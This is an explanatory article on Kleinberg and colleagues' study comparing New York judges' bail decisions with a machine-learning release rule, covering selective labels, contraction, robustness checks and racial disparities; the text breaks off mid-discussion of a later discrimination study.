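# "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions": the New York bail study by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec, Ludwig and Mullainathan

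## The bail decision, the New York data and the prediction rule

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2018) tests whether a machine-learning algorithm can predict defendants' behavior before trial better than the judges who decide whether to jail them. In simulations on New York City cases, a release rule based on the algorithm's predictions cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without changing the share of defendants jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing missed court dates.

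The five authors, three computer scientists and two economists, studied the bail decision, which American courts make millions of times a year. A wrong decision can do harm either way, since a released defendant may disappear and a jailed one may lose months of freedom and a job without being guilty of anything. The study uses "crime" to mean the outcome that the law tells judges to predict. In the New York results, that outcome is failure to appear (FTA), a missed court hearing before the case is resolved, unless the authors name another.

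### The bail hearing

Soon after an arrest in New York City, the defendant comes before a judge for arraignment. If the case does not end there, the judge decides where the defendant will wait for it to be resolved. During the study period, state law gave the judge three options (*Securing order; when required*, Justia, 2015): release the defendant on recognizance (a promise to return, without paying money), set bail, or commit the defendant to custody (remand). A defendant who posts cash bail gets it back, less a small fee, after attending every court date. One who uses a bail bondsman pays a nonrefundable fee.

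Judges rarely remand defendants outright. In cases that continued past arraignment in 2016, they released 69% of defendants on recognizance, set bail for 28% and remanded 1%, according to *Annual Report 2016* from the nonprofit New York City Criminal Justice Agency (Ferri, Koppel and Wilson, 2018). Those figures come from three years after the study's data end, but they illustrate the general point that most people in New York's jails before trial were there because a judge had set bail and nobody had paid it.

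In most of the United States, a judge at this hearing weighs the risk that the defendant will flee and the risk that the defendant will commit a new crime. New York allowed judges to consider only the risk of flight. Section 510.30 of the Criminal Procedure Law, in Justia's 2010 text, told them to consider "the kind and degree of control or restriction that is necessary" to get the defendant back to court. The factors it listed were character, job and finances, family ties, length of residence, criminal record, past attendance, the weight of the evidence and the likely sentence. The weight of the evidence counted only as a clue to whether the defendant would return, so the working-paper version of the study (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) slightly oversimplifies the statute when it says that guilt does not enter the decision.

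The omission of dangerousness was deliberate. The Center on the Administration of Criminal Law's *Preventive Detention in New York* (2017) traces it to the late 1960s, when a state commission drafted a clause that would have let judges consider whether a defendant "would be a danger to society". The commission's main argument was candor: judges who thought a defendant dangerous already set bail too high to pay, so the law might as well say so. Civil liberties groups and legal aid lawyers replied that nobody could predict such danger and that the clause would fall hardest on poor people and people of color. The commission dropped it in 1969, and the 1970 code passed without it. The legislature made a partial exception in 2012, during the study period, for charges of violence within a family or household. There, according to Justia's *2017 New York Laws*, judges also had to consider violations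 of protection orders and any history with firearms. (A 2019 reform rewrote much of the procedure but kept court attendance as the test.)

So the legal question was narrow, and judges already had a statistical aid for answering it. Since June 2003 the Criminal Justice Agency had interviewed most defendants before arraignment and scored them on six items:

- a working telephone
- an address in the New York City area
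- full-time work, school or training
- someone expected at the arraignment
- no earlier bench warrants, the warrants a judge issues when a defendant misses court
- no other open cases

The score ran from −13 to +12. Seven points or more earned a recommendation for release, three to six meant moderate risk, and anything lower meant high risk. The warrant item was worth plus or minus five points, so a defendant with one old bench warrant and perfect answers to everything else scored +2 and was classed as high risk.

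The crude checklist worked to some extent. Siddiqi (2007), in *An Evaluation of CJA's New Release-Recommendation System*, followed people arrested between November 2003 and January 2004. Among those released, 7% of the low-risk group missed court, against 14% of the moderate group and 21% of the high-risk group. Judges released 77%, 70% and 37% of the three groups, respectively, on recognizance at arraignment. Siddiqi could not tell whether judges were following the score or would have made much the same choices without it. This hardly matters for the later study, which compared its algorithm with judges who had the checklist.

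### Why the authors treated bail as a prediction problem

Economists who study policy usually want to know what causes what. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) argued in *Prediction Policy Problems* that many decisions do not require knowledge of cause and effect. In their example, someone facing a drought and deciding whether to pay for a rain dance has to know whether rain dances cause rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a good forecast, because the umbrella has no effect on the weather.

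They put the distinction into one line of calculus. Let $X_0$ be the choice, $Y$ the outcome and $\pi$ the payoff. Then

$$\frac{d\pi(X_0,Y)}{dX_0}=\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y)+\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}$$

The first term is the direct value of the choice, which depends on what $Y$ turns out to be, so the decision-maker has to predict $Y$. The second term contains the effect of the choice on the outcome, and estimating that effect requires causal inference. The second term is zero in the umbrella example, while the first term is zero in the rain dance example.

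The 2015 paper analyzed hip and knee replacements for elderly patients, which are worth the pain only if the patient lives long enough to benefit. It named bail as another case, citing an early unpublished version of the New York study. Bail fits because the value of jailing someone depends on what that person would have done if released, which the judge's choice does not change. Money bail fits less well than a plain choice between jail and release. It is supposed to change behavior by giving the defendant something to lose, and how well it does so is a question of causation rather than prediction. The study mostly sets that question aside by treating the judge's options as release or detention.

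Treating a problem as pure prediction also changes which statistical tools make sense. Ordinary regression is designed to produce unbiased estimates of how much each factor matters. A forecaster can accept biased estimates if the forecasts improve, and machine-learning methods are built to make that trade.

### The data

The raw file held 1,460,462 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Of these, 758,027 involved a decision about pretrial release. About half the cases drop out, in part because many end before a bail decision. The Criminal Justice Agency found that 37% of cases in 2016 ended at arraignment, nearly all of them with a guilty plea or some form of dismissal.

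The authors then locked away a random 203,338 cases and did not touch them until the final draft. Researchers who try many versions of an analysis on the same data can end up fitting its accidents without noticing, and a sealed sample gives an honest last check. They split the remaining 554,689 cases at random:

| Set | Share | Approximate cases | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 40% | 222,000 | Building the algorithm |
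| Imputation | 40% | 222,000 | Estimating outcomes for detained defendants |
| Test | 20% | 111,000 | Comparing the algorithm with judges |

Using a separate imputation set helps avoid overstating the algorithm's performance. If the same cases had been used to train the algorithm and to fill in the missing outcomes, its errors would have appeared in both the predictions and the imputed outcomes, and partly cancelled out.

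In the working data, 73.6% of defendants were released before trial, and 15.2% of those missed a court date. Nobody knows what the other 26.4% would have done if released. The algorithm could therefore learn only from released defendants, although it can predict risk for anyone.

The record of release is an imperfect measure of the judge's decision. The judge chose among recognizance, an amount of bail and remand, but the analysis has only two categories, released and detained. A defendant who paid $5,000 bail counts as released, as does one freed on recognizance, while a defendant who could not pay $500 counts as detained. What the study treats as the judge's decision therefore depends partly on what the defendant could pay. If a judge wanted to release someone but overestimated what the family could raise, the data show the same outcome as if the judge had wanted that person in jail. Kleinberg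 and his coauthors were aware of this and later checked whether the need to guess what defendants can pay accounts for their results.

### How the algorithm predicts

The algorithm used the defendant's age, current charge and prior record, including earlier failures to appear. Kleinberg and his coauthors left out race, ethnicity and gender. The algorithm also lacked information a judge could see or hear, such as the defendant's manner in court, the lawyers' arguments and the answers to the checklist interview about work and home.

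The method is called gradient-boosted decision trees. A single decision tree sorts defendants with a series of yes-or-no questions. It might first separate defendants who have missed court before from those who have not, then divide each branch by age, then by type of charge. Each branch ends in a group of similar defendants, and the tree's prediction for a new member of the group is the share of the group who failed to appear.

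One small tree is a poor forecaster. Boosting improves on it in steps:

1. Fit a small tree to the training cases and compare its predictions with what happened.
2. Fit a second tree to the errors, so that it concentrates on defendants whose risk the first tree put too high or too low.
3. Add a fraction of the second tree's output to the first tree's prediction.
4. Repeat, each time fitting a new tree to the errors that remain, and convert the running total into a probability.

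The trees improve prediction by capturing how factors combine. An old missed hearing may mean something different for a 19-year-old on a drug charge than for a 50-year-old man on an assault charge, and the trees can pick that up without anyone specifying it in advance. But with enough trees, the model memorizes the training cases, including their quirks. Modelers usually guard against this by limiting the size and number of the trees. They choose the limits by cross-validation, which means fitting the model on all but one slice of the training data, measuring how well it predicts that slice, and repeating with other slices and other limits.

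On the test set, the algorithm reached an AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.707. This means that if one released defendant who missed court and one who did not are picked at random, the algorithm gives the higher predicted risk to the one who missed court 70.7% of the time. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time. The algorithm's predictions are useful but far from perfect, and the study does not depend on their being right about any particular person.

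To see whether a simpler method would have done as well, the authors compared the trees with logistic regression, the standard tool for yes-or-no outcomes, which in its basic form gives each characteristic a fixed weight and adds up the weights. The two methods agreed on only 30.6% of the defendants in the riskiest 1%. Some of this disagreement is surely mild, since a person just inside the top 1% on one list may be just outside it on the other. But a rule that jails people in order of risk starts with the riskiest, so the choice of method largely determines whom it jails first. The label "among the riskiest 1%" also calls for caution, because another reasonable model would often have put someone else in that group.

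### The riskiest defendants, and what their release proves

"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" compares the predicted risk of each defendant in the test set with the judge's decision. The riskiest 1% had an average predicted risk of 62.6%, about four times the overall rate of failure to appear. Judges released 48.5% of them, or roughly 540 of 1,100 people.

The outcomes mostly rule out the possibility that the algorithm was wrong about those 540 and that the judges had seen something reassuring that was not in the files. Of the released members of the group, 56.3% failed to appear. That is about six percentage points below the prediction, so judges may have been slightly able to pick out the lower-risk defendants in the group, or the algorithm may slightly overestimate the highest risks. According to the 2017 working paper, 62.7% of those released also went on to commit other new crimes,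 and 4.8% committed murder, rape or robbery.

It is tempting to stop there and conclude that judges cannot recognize a bad risk. The authors did not, and a small model of the judge's choice shows why. Suppose that each failure to appear by a released defendant costs the judge (or society, as the judge sees it) an amount $a$, and that each detention costs $b$. Let $p$ be the probability that a given defendant will fail to appear if released. Releasing that defendant has an expected cost of $a \times p$, and detention costs $b$ for certain. The judge does better to release whenever

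$$p < \frac{b}{a}$$

The ratio $b/a$ is the judge's risk threshold. Neither the law nor the data fixes its value, which can be high. A judge who thinks that jailing someone before trial is 70% as bad as a missed hearing has a threshold of 0.7, and will knowingly release a defendant with a 62.6% risk. This is a reasonable view, since a stay in a New York City jail lasted about two months on average. A judge who thinks detention is worse than a missed hearing has a threshold above 1 and should never jail anyone to prevent a missed hearing.

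Judges could therefore release very risky defendants even if they predicted risk perfectly. The data show judges' decisions, which depend on both how risky they believe a defendant is and how willing they are to accept that risk. A later study of the city's courts, a report for the University of Chicago Crime Lab (2024), started from the same difficulty, because release decisions that look like errors may reflect judges' preferences or information missing from the data.

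Tolerance of risk does not easily explain why judges detained 26.4% of all defendants. Many people with a predicted risk far below 62.6% went to jail, while half of the riskiest group went home. If all judges had the same high threshold and ranked defendants as the algorithm did, they would have detained very few people. But judges may differ widely in their thresholds, with strict ones detaining many people and lenient ones releasing the riskiest. Or the detained defendants may have been riskier than their files suggest, which can't be checked from their records because they never had the chance to miss a court date.

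## Comparing judges with the rule when jailed defendants' outcomes are unknown

Kleinberg and colleagues use gang tattoos to illustrate how jailed defendants could be riskier than they appear in the data. Suppose that young defendants with tattoos often miss court, that judges know this and jail all of them, and that the data do not record tattoos. Then every young defendant with a known outcome is untattooed. An analyst who fills in the missing outcomes using released defendants of the same age and record will underestimate how often the tattooed defendants would miss court.

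An invented example shows how large the error can be. Of 100 young defendants with identical files, 20 have tattoos. If released, half of those 20 would miss court, compared with 10% of the other 80. Judges jail the 20 with tattoos and release the rest, eight of whom miss court. The analyst applies that 10% rate to the 20 in jail and forecasts that freeing them would add two failures to appear, when it would add ten.

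Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. A label is a recorded outcome, and past decision-makers' choices determined who has one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes the problem to evaluation data that come from the decision system researchers hope to improve.

The size of the error has a simple form. Let $x$ be the part of a defendant's risk that the recorded facts account for, and $z$ the part that only the judge can perceive, so that the true risk is $x+z$. Giving jailed defendants the failure rate of released defendants with the same $x$ produces an error of

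$$\text{imputed risk}-\text{true risk}=E[z\mid\text{released},x]-E[z\mid\text{jailed},x]$$

In the tattoo example this is 10% minus 50%, or −40 percentage points. In real cases, nobody can observe the second term. The error is zero if the judge's extra impressions have nothing to do with risk. It is positive if judges misread people and jail those who look bad but are safer than their files suggest. The imputation then understates the benefit of releasing them.

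Missing outcomes are a problem only when a rule would have released someone whom the judge jailed, because there is no record of whether that person would have missed court. If the rule would instead have jailed someone whom the judge released, the record shows whether that person missed court, so an analyst knows whether jail would have prevented a failure or been unnecessary. The study's firmest evidence therefore comes from simulations that put more people in jail.

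### Contraction

In another invented example, two judges each hear 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 15 fail to appear. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 12 fail to appear. Starting from the lenient judge's 90, the rule detains the ten with the highest predicted risk. If five of those ten missed court, the remaining 80 include ten who failed to appear, two fewer than among the strict judge's 80. This comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done, because it uses only the outcomes of defendants who were released.

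One could also stop after detaining the six riskiest defendants. If three of those six had missed court when released, detaining them all would leave 84 people free and 12 failures. That is as many failures as under the strict judge, with four fewer people in jail.

This is called contraction because it shrinks the group that lenient judges released. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) also presented it to computer scientists in *The Selective Labels Problem*. The method works only if lenient and strict judges hear similar defendants. Defendants in New York get whichever judge is sitting that day, which may be close to random assignment even though there is no lottery.

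Kleinberg and colleagues sorted cases into cells by borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week. One cell might hold the Monday cases at a Brooklyn courthouse in February 2009. They kept the 577 cells with at least five judges, a total of 313,601 cases, and divided the cases in each cell into five groups by how lenient the judge was.

Then they used a regression to predict each defendant's failure rate from the defendant's characteristics, and measured how much the predicted rate differed across the five groups in a cell. They compared these differences with those they got after shuffling the group labels at random 1,000 times. If lenient judges drew easier cases, the real differences would tend to be larger than the shuffled ones. They were not, either citywide or within the boroughs, and versions of the test aimed at high-risk defendants gave similar results. The test covers only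 recorded traits, but a courtroom schedule seems unlikely to sort defendants by demeanor and not by criminal record.

The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth detained 6.6 percentage points more and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear. Detaining defendants whom the most lenient judges released, highest predicted risk first, would have achieved the same reduction with only 2.8 points of extra detention. Detaining the full 6.6 points more in this way would have cut failures to appear by 20.1%.

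| Judges, compared with the most lenient fifth | Extra detention (points) | Fewer failures | Extra detention the rule needs for the same cut (points) | Fewer failures under the rule at the judges' detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second fifth | 6.6 | 9.9% | 2.8 | 20.1% |
| Third fifth | 9.6 | 13.7% | 4.2 | 26.9% |
| Fourth fifth | 13.5 | 20.6% | 6.8 | 34.9% |
| Strictest fifth | 22.3 | 30.7% | 11.2 | 49.8% |
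| Average of the four | 13.0 | 18.7% | 6.3 | 32.9% |

On average, the rule needed about half as much extra detention as the judges to prevent the same number of failures, or prevented about three-quarters more failures with the same extra detention. Learning only from released defendants cannot make the algorithm look better than it is in this comparison, because a badly trained algorithm would pick the wrong people to detain, and their recorded outcomes would show the mistake.

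The same exercise helps show whether judges merely tolerate a lot of risk. If a strict judge ranked defendants as the algorithm does but had a lower threshold for jailing them, the extra detainees would be the riskiest people whom lenient judges release. The second fifth of judges could have found all their extra detainees among the riskiest 12.0% of defendants. Only 33.2% came from that group, and the rest came from all over the risk distribution. These judges did better than if they had picked extra detainees at random, but differences in threshold cannot explain whom they picked.

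Contraction also corresponds to a possible policy of warning judges when they are about to release someone whose predicted risk is above a set level. If judges obeyed every warning, the first extra percentage point of detention would cut failures to appear by nearly 5%. The New York data cannot show how often judges would obey.

### The skill of lenient judges

Contraction keeps the lenient judges' own detentions, which covered 17.1% of their defendants. If those judges were unusually good at reading people, they would already have jailed the high-risk defendants whose risk doesn't show in the case files. Part of the rule's advantage over stricter judges would then come from the lenient judges' decisions.

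Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by training another model only on defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges, then using it to predict failures among those released by stricter judges. The predictions were close to the actual failure rates for all four stricter groups, among both low-risk and high-risk defendants. They would have been too low if the lenient judges had been better at screening.

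That match suggests that judges' impressions of defendants add little to the information in the file. If those impressions were informative and all judges read people equally well, strict judges' releases should be safer than lenient judges' releases with the same files, because strict judges release fewer of these defendants. A model trained on lenient judges' releases should then predict too many failures among strict judges' releases, but it did not. Lenient judges might instead be better at reading people, but that advantage would have to offset the strict judges' selectivity almost exactly at four different levels of strictness, which is much less plausible.

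The authors also compared each judge's results across cells in which that judge's release rate differed. If a judge releases more people in some cells because the defendants there come across well, those released should fail less often than their files predict. The authors found no relationship between a judge's release rate and the gap between actual and predicted failures (an estimate of 0.012 with a standard error of 0.012). This is weaker evidence, because a judge who relaxed the standard in some cells could produce the opposite pattern, and the two effects could cancel.

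None of these tests covers defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail. There may be defendants whom any judge would detain, perhaps because they shouted a threat in the courtroom. Nobody has observed what such defendants do when released, so comparing judges can't show how they would behave. This matters for a rule that decides every case, because it might release them, while contraction never has to.

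### Reranking and the headline figures

The study's best-known numbers come from reranking, which ignores the judges' decisions and releases defendants in order of predicted risk, lowest first. Where the rule and the judge both release someone, the simulation uses the recorded outcome. Where the rule releases someone whom the judge jailed, it imputes an outcome from released defendants with similar files in the separate imputation set. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of all defendants, including those jailed, so that policies with different release rates can be compared.

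Under the judges' decisions, 11.3% of all defendants failed to appear in court. The rule would lower this to 8.5% while jailing the same share of defendants, a 24.7% reduction, or about 280 fewer failures to appear per 10,000 defendants. Alternatively, it could jail 41.9% fewer people, or roughly 1,100 fewer per 10,000 defendants, with no increase in failures to appear. Both estimates assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar files.

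Kleinberg and colleagues compared the rule separately with each of the 25 judges who heard the most cases, and it did better than every one, so its advantage was not due to a few bad judges with heavy caseloads. They also considered whether judges release risky people because the jails are full. When they made the rule match the judges' release rate within each borough and each three-month period, the failure rate barely changed, at 8.6%. They also trained the algorithm on data from 2008–2012 and tested it on early 2013, and the results were no weaker.

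Of the two headline figures, the one that keeps the jailing rate fixed deserves more confidence. Keeping the rate fixed amounts to a series of swaps, in which a risky released defendant goes to jail and a safer jailed one goes free. Kleinberg and his colleagues measured the two halves of the swaps separately and found that most of the gain came from jailing risky defendants, whose outcomes are on record because judges had released them. Toward the end of the series, the rule even released people of above-average risk, because there was still so much to gain from jailing the other defendant in the swap.

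The 41.9% figure depends far more on imputation, because it requires a large net release of people whom judges jailed. That release would lower the detention rate to about 15.3%, below the 17.1% rate of even the most lenient fifth of judges.

Many released defendants had posted bail that they would lose by skipping court. Applying their failure rates to jailed defendants also assumes that, under the rule, jailed defendants could be given bail terms that they could meet and that would work equally well.

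### How bad the missing outcomes could be

To see how much hidden risk the result can withstand, the authors used a multiplier, $\alpha$. At each level of predicted risk $\hat y$, they looked up the share of defendants whom the most lenient fifth released. Up to that share, they accepted the imputed risk. For anyone the rule released beyond it, they replaced $\hat y$ with

$$\min(1,\alpha\hat y)$$

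With $\alpha=2$, a defendant in this extra group with a predicted risk of 20% has an assumed risk of 40%. With $\alpha=\infty$, every member of the group is assumed to fail to appear, as if the most lenient judges had made no mistaken detentions.

The stated gains shrink but survive, falling in the worst case to 14.4% less crime or 18.5% less jailing. The working paper's table, however, is inconsistent with itself. It prints both the percentage gains and the failure and jailing rates behind them, and in the worst-case column the two do not agree:

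| | α = 1 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime reduction, as printed | 24.7% | 23.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% | 14.4% |
| Crime reduction, recomputed from the printed rates | 24.7% | 23.1% | 21.5% | 18.3% | 7.5% |
| Jailing reduction, as printed | 41.9% | 38.4% | 34.9% | 29.4% | 18.5% |
| Jailing reduction, recomputed from the printed rates | 42% | 38% | 34% | 27% | 11% |

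The worst-case failure rate in the table is 0.1049, only 7.5% below the judges' 0.1134. The worst-case jailing rate is 0.2343, about 11% below the judges' 0.264. These reductions don't match the percentages printed in the table, which the paper's text uses when it reports that 58.3% of the crime gain and 44.2% of the jailing gain remain. If the printed rates are correct, only about 30% and 27% remain. The table doesn't show which set is wrong. The rule beats the judges either way, but its safety margin may be about half as wide as the paper states.

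The "worst case" is also not quite the worst possible. Even with $\alpha=\infty$, the calculation relies on the imputed risk being accurate for defendants whom typical judges jailed but the most lenient judges would have released. This assumption is reasonable and is supported by the match between predicted and actual failures across judges.

### Other data and other methods

Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the reranking on US Department of Justice records of 151,461 felony defendants arrested in 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009. Most of these counties let judges consider danger as well as flight, so the algorithm predicted either a failure to appear or a new arrest. At the judges' release rate, the rule cut this broader measure of crime by 18.8%. At the judges' crime rate, it jailed 24.5% fewer people. They made the rule match the judges' release rate in each county and year,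 so its gains could not come from jailing everyone in a high-crime county and nobody in a low-crime one.

The national result makes it less likely that the findings are peculiar to New York, but it does not solve the selective labels problem. The federal records do not identify judges, so contraction cannot be used and the result depends entirely on imputed outcomes for jailed defendants.

Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018) tried to build the uncertainty into their estimates in *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*. Using 165,055 nonviolent cases from a large city, they compared release on recognizance with setting bail, which allowed for bail itself affecting behavior. From each case file, they estimated the chance that the judge sets bail and the chance of a missed court date with and without bail. They then added an unseen factor, such as demeanor, that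 could influence all three, and used Bayesian statistics to find how strong its influence could be without contradicting the data. This method gives a range of failure rates for a proposed policy instead of a single number.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on artificial datasets modeled on the real cases, where they knew what every defendant would have done under either decision. When they hid those outcomes, the method recovered the true effects of policies under a variety of conditions. They also found that one can often rank defendants accurately by risk without knowing their true level of risk. If that is true in New York, hidden information is a bigger threat to the size of the reranking gains than to the order in which the rule would release people.

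More recently, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues developed a statistical framework for evaluating human decisions and AI recommendations under selective labels, using either experimental or observational data. D'Amour says this work improves on the rules of thumb that evaluators currently use.

How much the treatment of missing outcomes matters is clear from Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*. They took 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from 2016 to 2020 and trained three types of model to predict failure to appear. For defendants whose detention hid what they would have done, including those who had not paid their bail, they tried five approaches:

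- keep the recorded outcome, which is almost always an appearance because the defendant was in custody
- count every such defendant as a failure to appear
- leave these defendants out
- leave them out, but give extra weight to the kinds of cases that rarely have a usable outcome
- fill in the outcome from the most similar defendants who were free to miss court

The predictions varied more with the choice among these approaches than with the choice of model, although reweighting gave almost the same predictions as leaving people out. The known outcomes were little help in choosing an approach, because every combination of approach and model scored between 9.8 and 11.5 on those cases, on a scale where 100 is perfect and zero is no better than chance.

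The New York algorithm used the third approach for training, and the reranking simulation used one close to the fifth. Steging and Zbiegień find the first two questionable as predictions but suggest that they could serve as lower and upper bounds, much as $\alpha=\infty$ does for New York. Their data named the magistrate in each case, but they did not compare lenient magistrates with strict ones. They removed the magistrate column before training because it should not affect whether a defendant appears.

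## Other crimes, race and family: what the rule leaves out of account

Knowing what every jailed defendant would have done if released would solve the selective labels problem, but the rule might still make worse decisions than judges. The comparisons so far count only missed court dates and people in jail. A judge may also care about violence, the racial makeup of the jail or a defendant's children, and may knowingly release a risky person for one of those reasons. Anyone who counts only missed court dates will wrongly treat that release as a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues call this error omitted-payoff bias.

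### A second goal in the judge's choice

In the simple model, the judge releases anyone whose risk $p$ is below $b/a$, the cost of a detention divided by the cost of a failure to appear. Now let $v$ be any extra value the judge sees in releasing a particular defendant. It is negative if the judge has an extra reason to jail that person. The judge releases whenever

$$p<\frac{b+v}{a}$$

so the threshold differs from one defendant to the next.

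Suppose a judge counts a missed court date as a harm of $a$ and jailing a defendant as a harm of $b=0.25a$. If nothing else mattered, the judge would jail anyone with more than a 25% risk of missing court. Of two invented defendants, the judge would jail a mother of small children with a 30% risk and release a man with a violent past and a 20% risk. But suppose release also has some other value to the judge, $v$, which is $+0.1a$ for her and $-0.1a$ for him. Their thresholds become 35% and 15%, so the judge releases her and jails him. A rule that reverses these two decisions prevents 0.1 missed court dates on average, a gain of $0.1a$, but loses $0.2a$ of the other value. The change therefore does harm by the judge's own values, even though it reduces missed court dates.

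When the rule and the judges jail the same number of people, the cost of detention cancels out. If the rule makes $s$ swaps, the full change in value is

$$a\times(\text{failures prevented})+s\,(\bar v_{\text{freed}}-\bar v_{\text{jailed}})$$

Here $\bar v_{\text{freed}}$ is the average $v$ of the people whom the rule frees and judges had jailed, and $\bar v_{\text{jailed}}$ is the average for the people whom it jails in their place. The headline comparison measures only the first term. Omitting the second term doesn't matter if average $v$ is about the same in the two groups, however much judges care about $v$. The comparison is misleading if the rule jails the people whom judges had special reasons to release.

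Kleinberg and his colleagues studied bail rather than sentencing largely because the bail judge's legal task is much narrower. A judge passing sentence may properly weigh punishment, remorse and mercy along with the chance of another offense, and a rule based on predicted reoffending would ignore most of that. Bail judges may still care about other things, but if a judge's private $v$ is something the law excludes, such as fear of a bad headline, a rule that ignores it may serve the public better.

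### Other crimes

In New York, the obvious candidate for $v$ is danger, which the statute mostly left out. If judges were accepting more missed court dates to keep violent people locked up, a rule based only on court attendance should release some of those people, and violent crime should rise.

In the simulations, the rule trained on failure to appear jailed the same share of defendants as the judges did, but also cut rearrests for other crimes by 11.1% and rearrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. These reranking results depend on imputed outcomes, which may be less reliable for violence than for court attendance. Still, the fall in rearrests is hard to reconcile with the idea that judges were accepting more missed court dates to prevent other crimes.

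Kleinberg and colleagues then trained the algorithm on murder, rape and robbery instead. With the same share of defendants in jail, the new rule cut those crimes by 57.3%, but failure to appear by only 3.4%. Evidently, the defendants most likely to miss court are mostly not the ones most likely to commit a serious violent crime. A court that wanted to prevent both would have to decide for itself how many missed hearings are as bad as one robbery, since that can't be predicted from data.

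What the pair of results does show is that judges' choices are hard to defend at either extreme. A judge who cares only about attendance could use the first rule, and one who cares only about grave violence could use the second, and each would do better on both counts than judges do now. (New York law would not have allowed the second rule for most defendants.)

### Race at the judges' jailing rate

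A city could reasonably refuse a rule that reduced missed court dates by jailing more Black and Hispanic defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore calculated who would be in jail under several versions of the rule, each of which detains the same share of defendants as judges do. Of all defendants in the data, 48.8% were Black and 33.2% were Hispanic.

| Policy | Fewer failures to appear | Black share of jailed defendants | Hispanic share of jailed defendants | Share of Black defendants in jail |
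|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | – | 57.3% | 31.6% | 31.0% |
| Rule without racial constraint | 24.7% | 59.8% | 30.2% | 32.4% |
| Rule matched to the judges' racial mix | 24.6% | 57.3% | 31.6% | 31.0% |
| Rule with equal detention rates for all groups | 23.0% | 48.8% | 33.2% | 26.4% |
| Rule with each group capped at the lower of its share of defendants and its share under judges | 22.7% | 48.8% | 31.6% | 26.4% |

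Judges jail Black defendants at a higher rate than others, and the unconstrained rule slightly widens this gap. Race is not one of the rule's inputs, but the inputs include prior records and current charges, which differ by race.

In the third row, the rule keeps the racial mix of detained defendants the same as under the judges. It ranks defendants by risk within each group and stops detaining members of a group when it reaches that group's quota. Nearly all of the 24.7% gain remains, because where the quota changes a decision, the rule releases a Black defendant just above the risk cutoff and detains someone just below it, and two people so close to the cutoff have nearly the same risk.

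Requiring equal detention rates across racial groups is a much stricter constraint. The proportion of Black defendants who are jailed falls from 31.0% to 26.4%, the citywide average, and the rule still prevents 23.0% of failures to appear. The last row also caps the Hispanic share of the jail population, because equalizing the rates would otherwise raise it above its level under judges. The cap reduces the percentage of failures prevented by another 0.3 points.

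The rule's advantage over judges does not come from jailing more Black defendants, and a city that cares about racial equality could have most of that advantage and most of the equality it wants. But the city would have to constrain the rule to reduce the racial disparity, because the unconstrained rule does not reduce it at this jailing rate.

### Race at the judges' crime rate

The other way to use the rule is to keep missed court dates where they are and empty the jails. In that simulation the rule jails 38.8% fewer Black defendants and 44.6% fewer Hispanic defendants than judges do, against 41.9% fewer overall. Whether this reduces racial disparity depends on how one measures it. The figures below are arithmetic from the study's group shares and percentage cuts:

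| | Judges | Rule at the judges' crime rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants in jail | 31.0% | 19.0% |
| Hispanic defendants in jail | 25.2% | 13.9% |
| All other defendants in jail | 16.2% | about 8% |
| Gap between Black and other non-Hispanic defendants | 14.8 points | about 11 points |
| Black rate as a multiple of that other group's rate | 1.9 | about 2.3 |
| Black share of jailed defendants | 57% | 60% |

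The absolute gap in detention rates between Black defendants and everyone else narrows by about a quarter, and far fewer Black defendants are detained. But the detention rate falls by a larger proportion for everyone else, so Black defendants' relative chance of detention rises, as does their share of the jail population.

The article's abstract reports that the gains are possible while reducing racial disparities. This is true of the constrained versions of the rule, and the unconstrained version also narrows the absolute gap. But the unconstrained version would not make the jail population less racially skewed. For the people concerned, the drop from 31.0% to 19.0% probably matters more than the ratio, though a civil rights lawyer could reasonably track the ratio.

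### Biased records

*When Machines Discriminate*, by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, raises the more basic objection that AI systems, including those used for bail recommendations, may be trained on biased data. The algorithm in the New York study uses records both as inputs and as the outcome it learns to predict.

The algorithm's inputs are more exposed to bias than the outcome it predicts, which is whether a defendant misses a hearing. Courts record a missed hearing wherever the defendant lives, whereas rearrests depend partly on where police patrol. Court records aren't neutral either, since a judge may excuse one person's absence and issue a warrant for another's. But if police arrest Black residents for conduct they overlook in others, Black defendants will have longer records than white defendants who are just as likely to return to court, and the algorithm will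 predict a higher risk for them.

*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020), which shares three authors with the bail study, answers the general form of this objection with a theoretical model. In the model, a policymaker wants more equal outcomes but has data with many kinds of bias. As long as the data carry some information about the outcome, the policymaker should train the algorithm in the usual way and pursue equality afterward, when choosing whom to release at a given risk. The quotas in the New York simulations do this.

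Rambachan and colleagues also find that, in their model, algorithms reduce discrimination compared with people making all the decisions. The result assumes that the algorithm's builder must disclose the data, the training procedure and the decision rule, which is a strong assumption for a commercial product. They offer the model as a baseline, so that critics have to identify which assumption fails. The model does not measure how a bail algorithm would treat Black and white defendants in practice.

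### Equal treatment for equal conduct

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) made that measurement in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, using nearly the same New York cases. They built a gradient-boosted tree model like the one in the bail study, again without race among the inputs. They then asked whether the model would release white and Black defendants at the same rate if their conduct after release would be the same.

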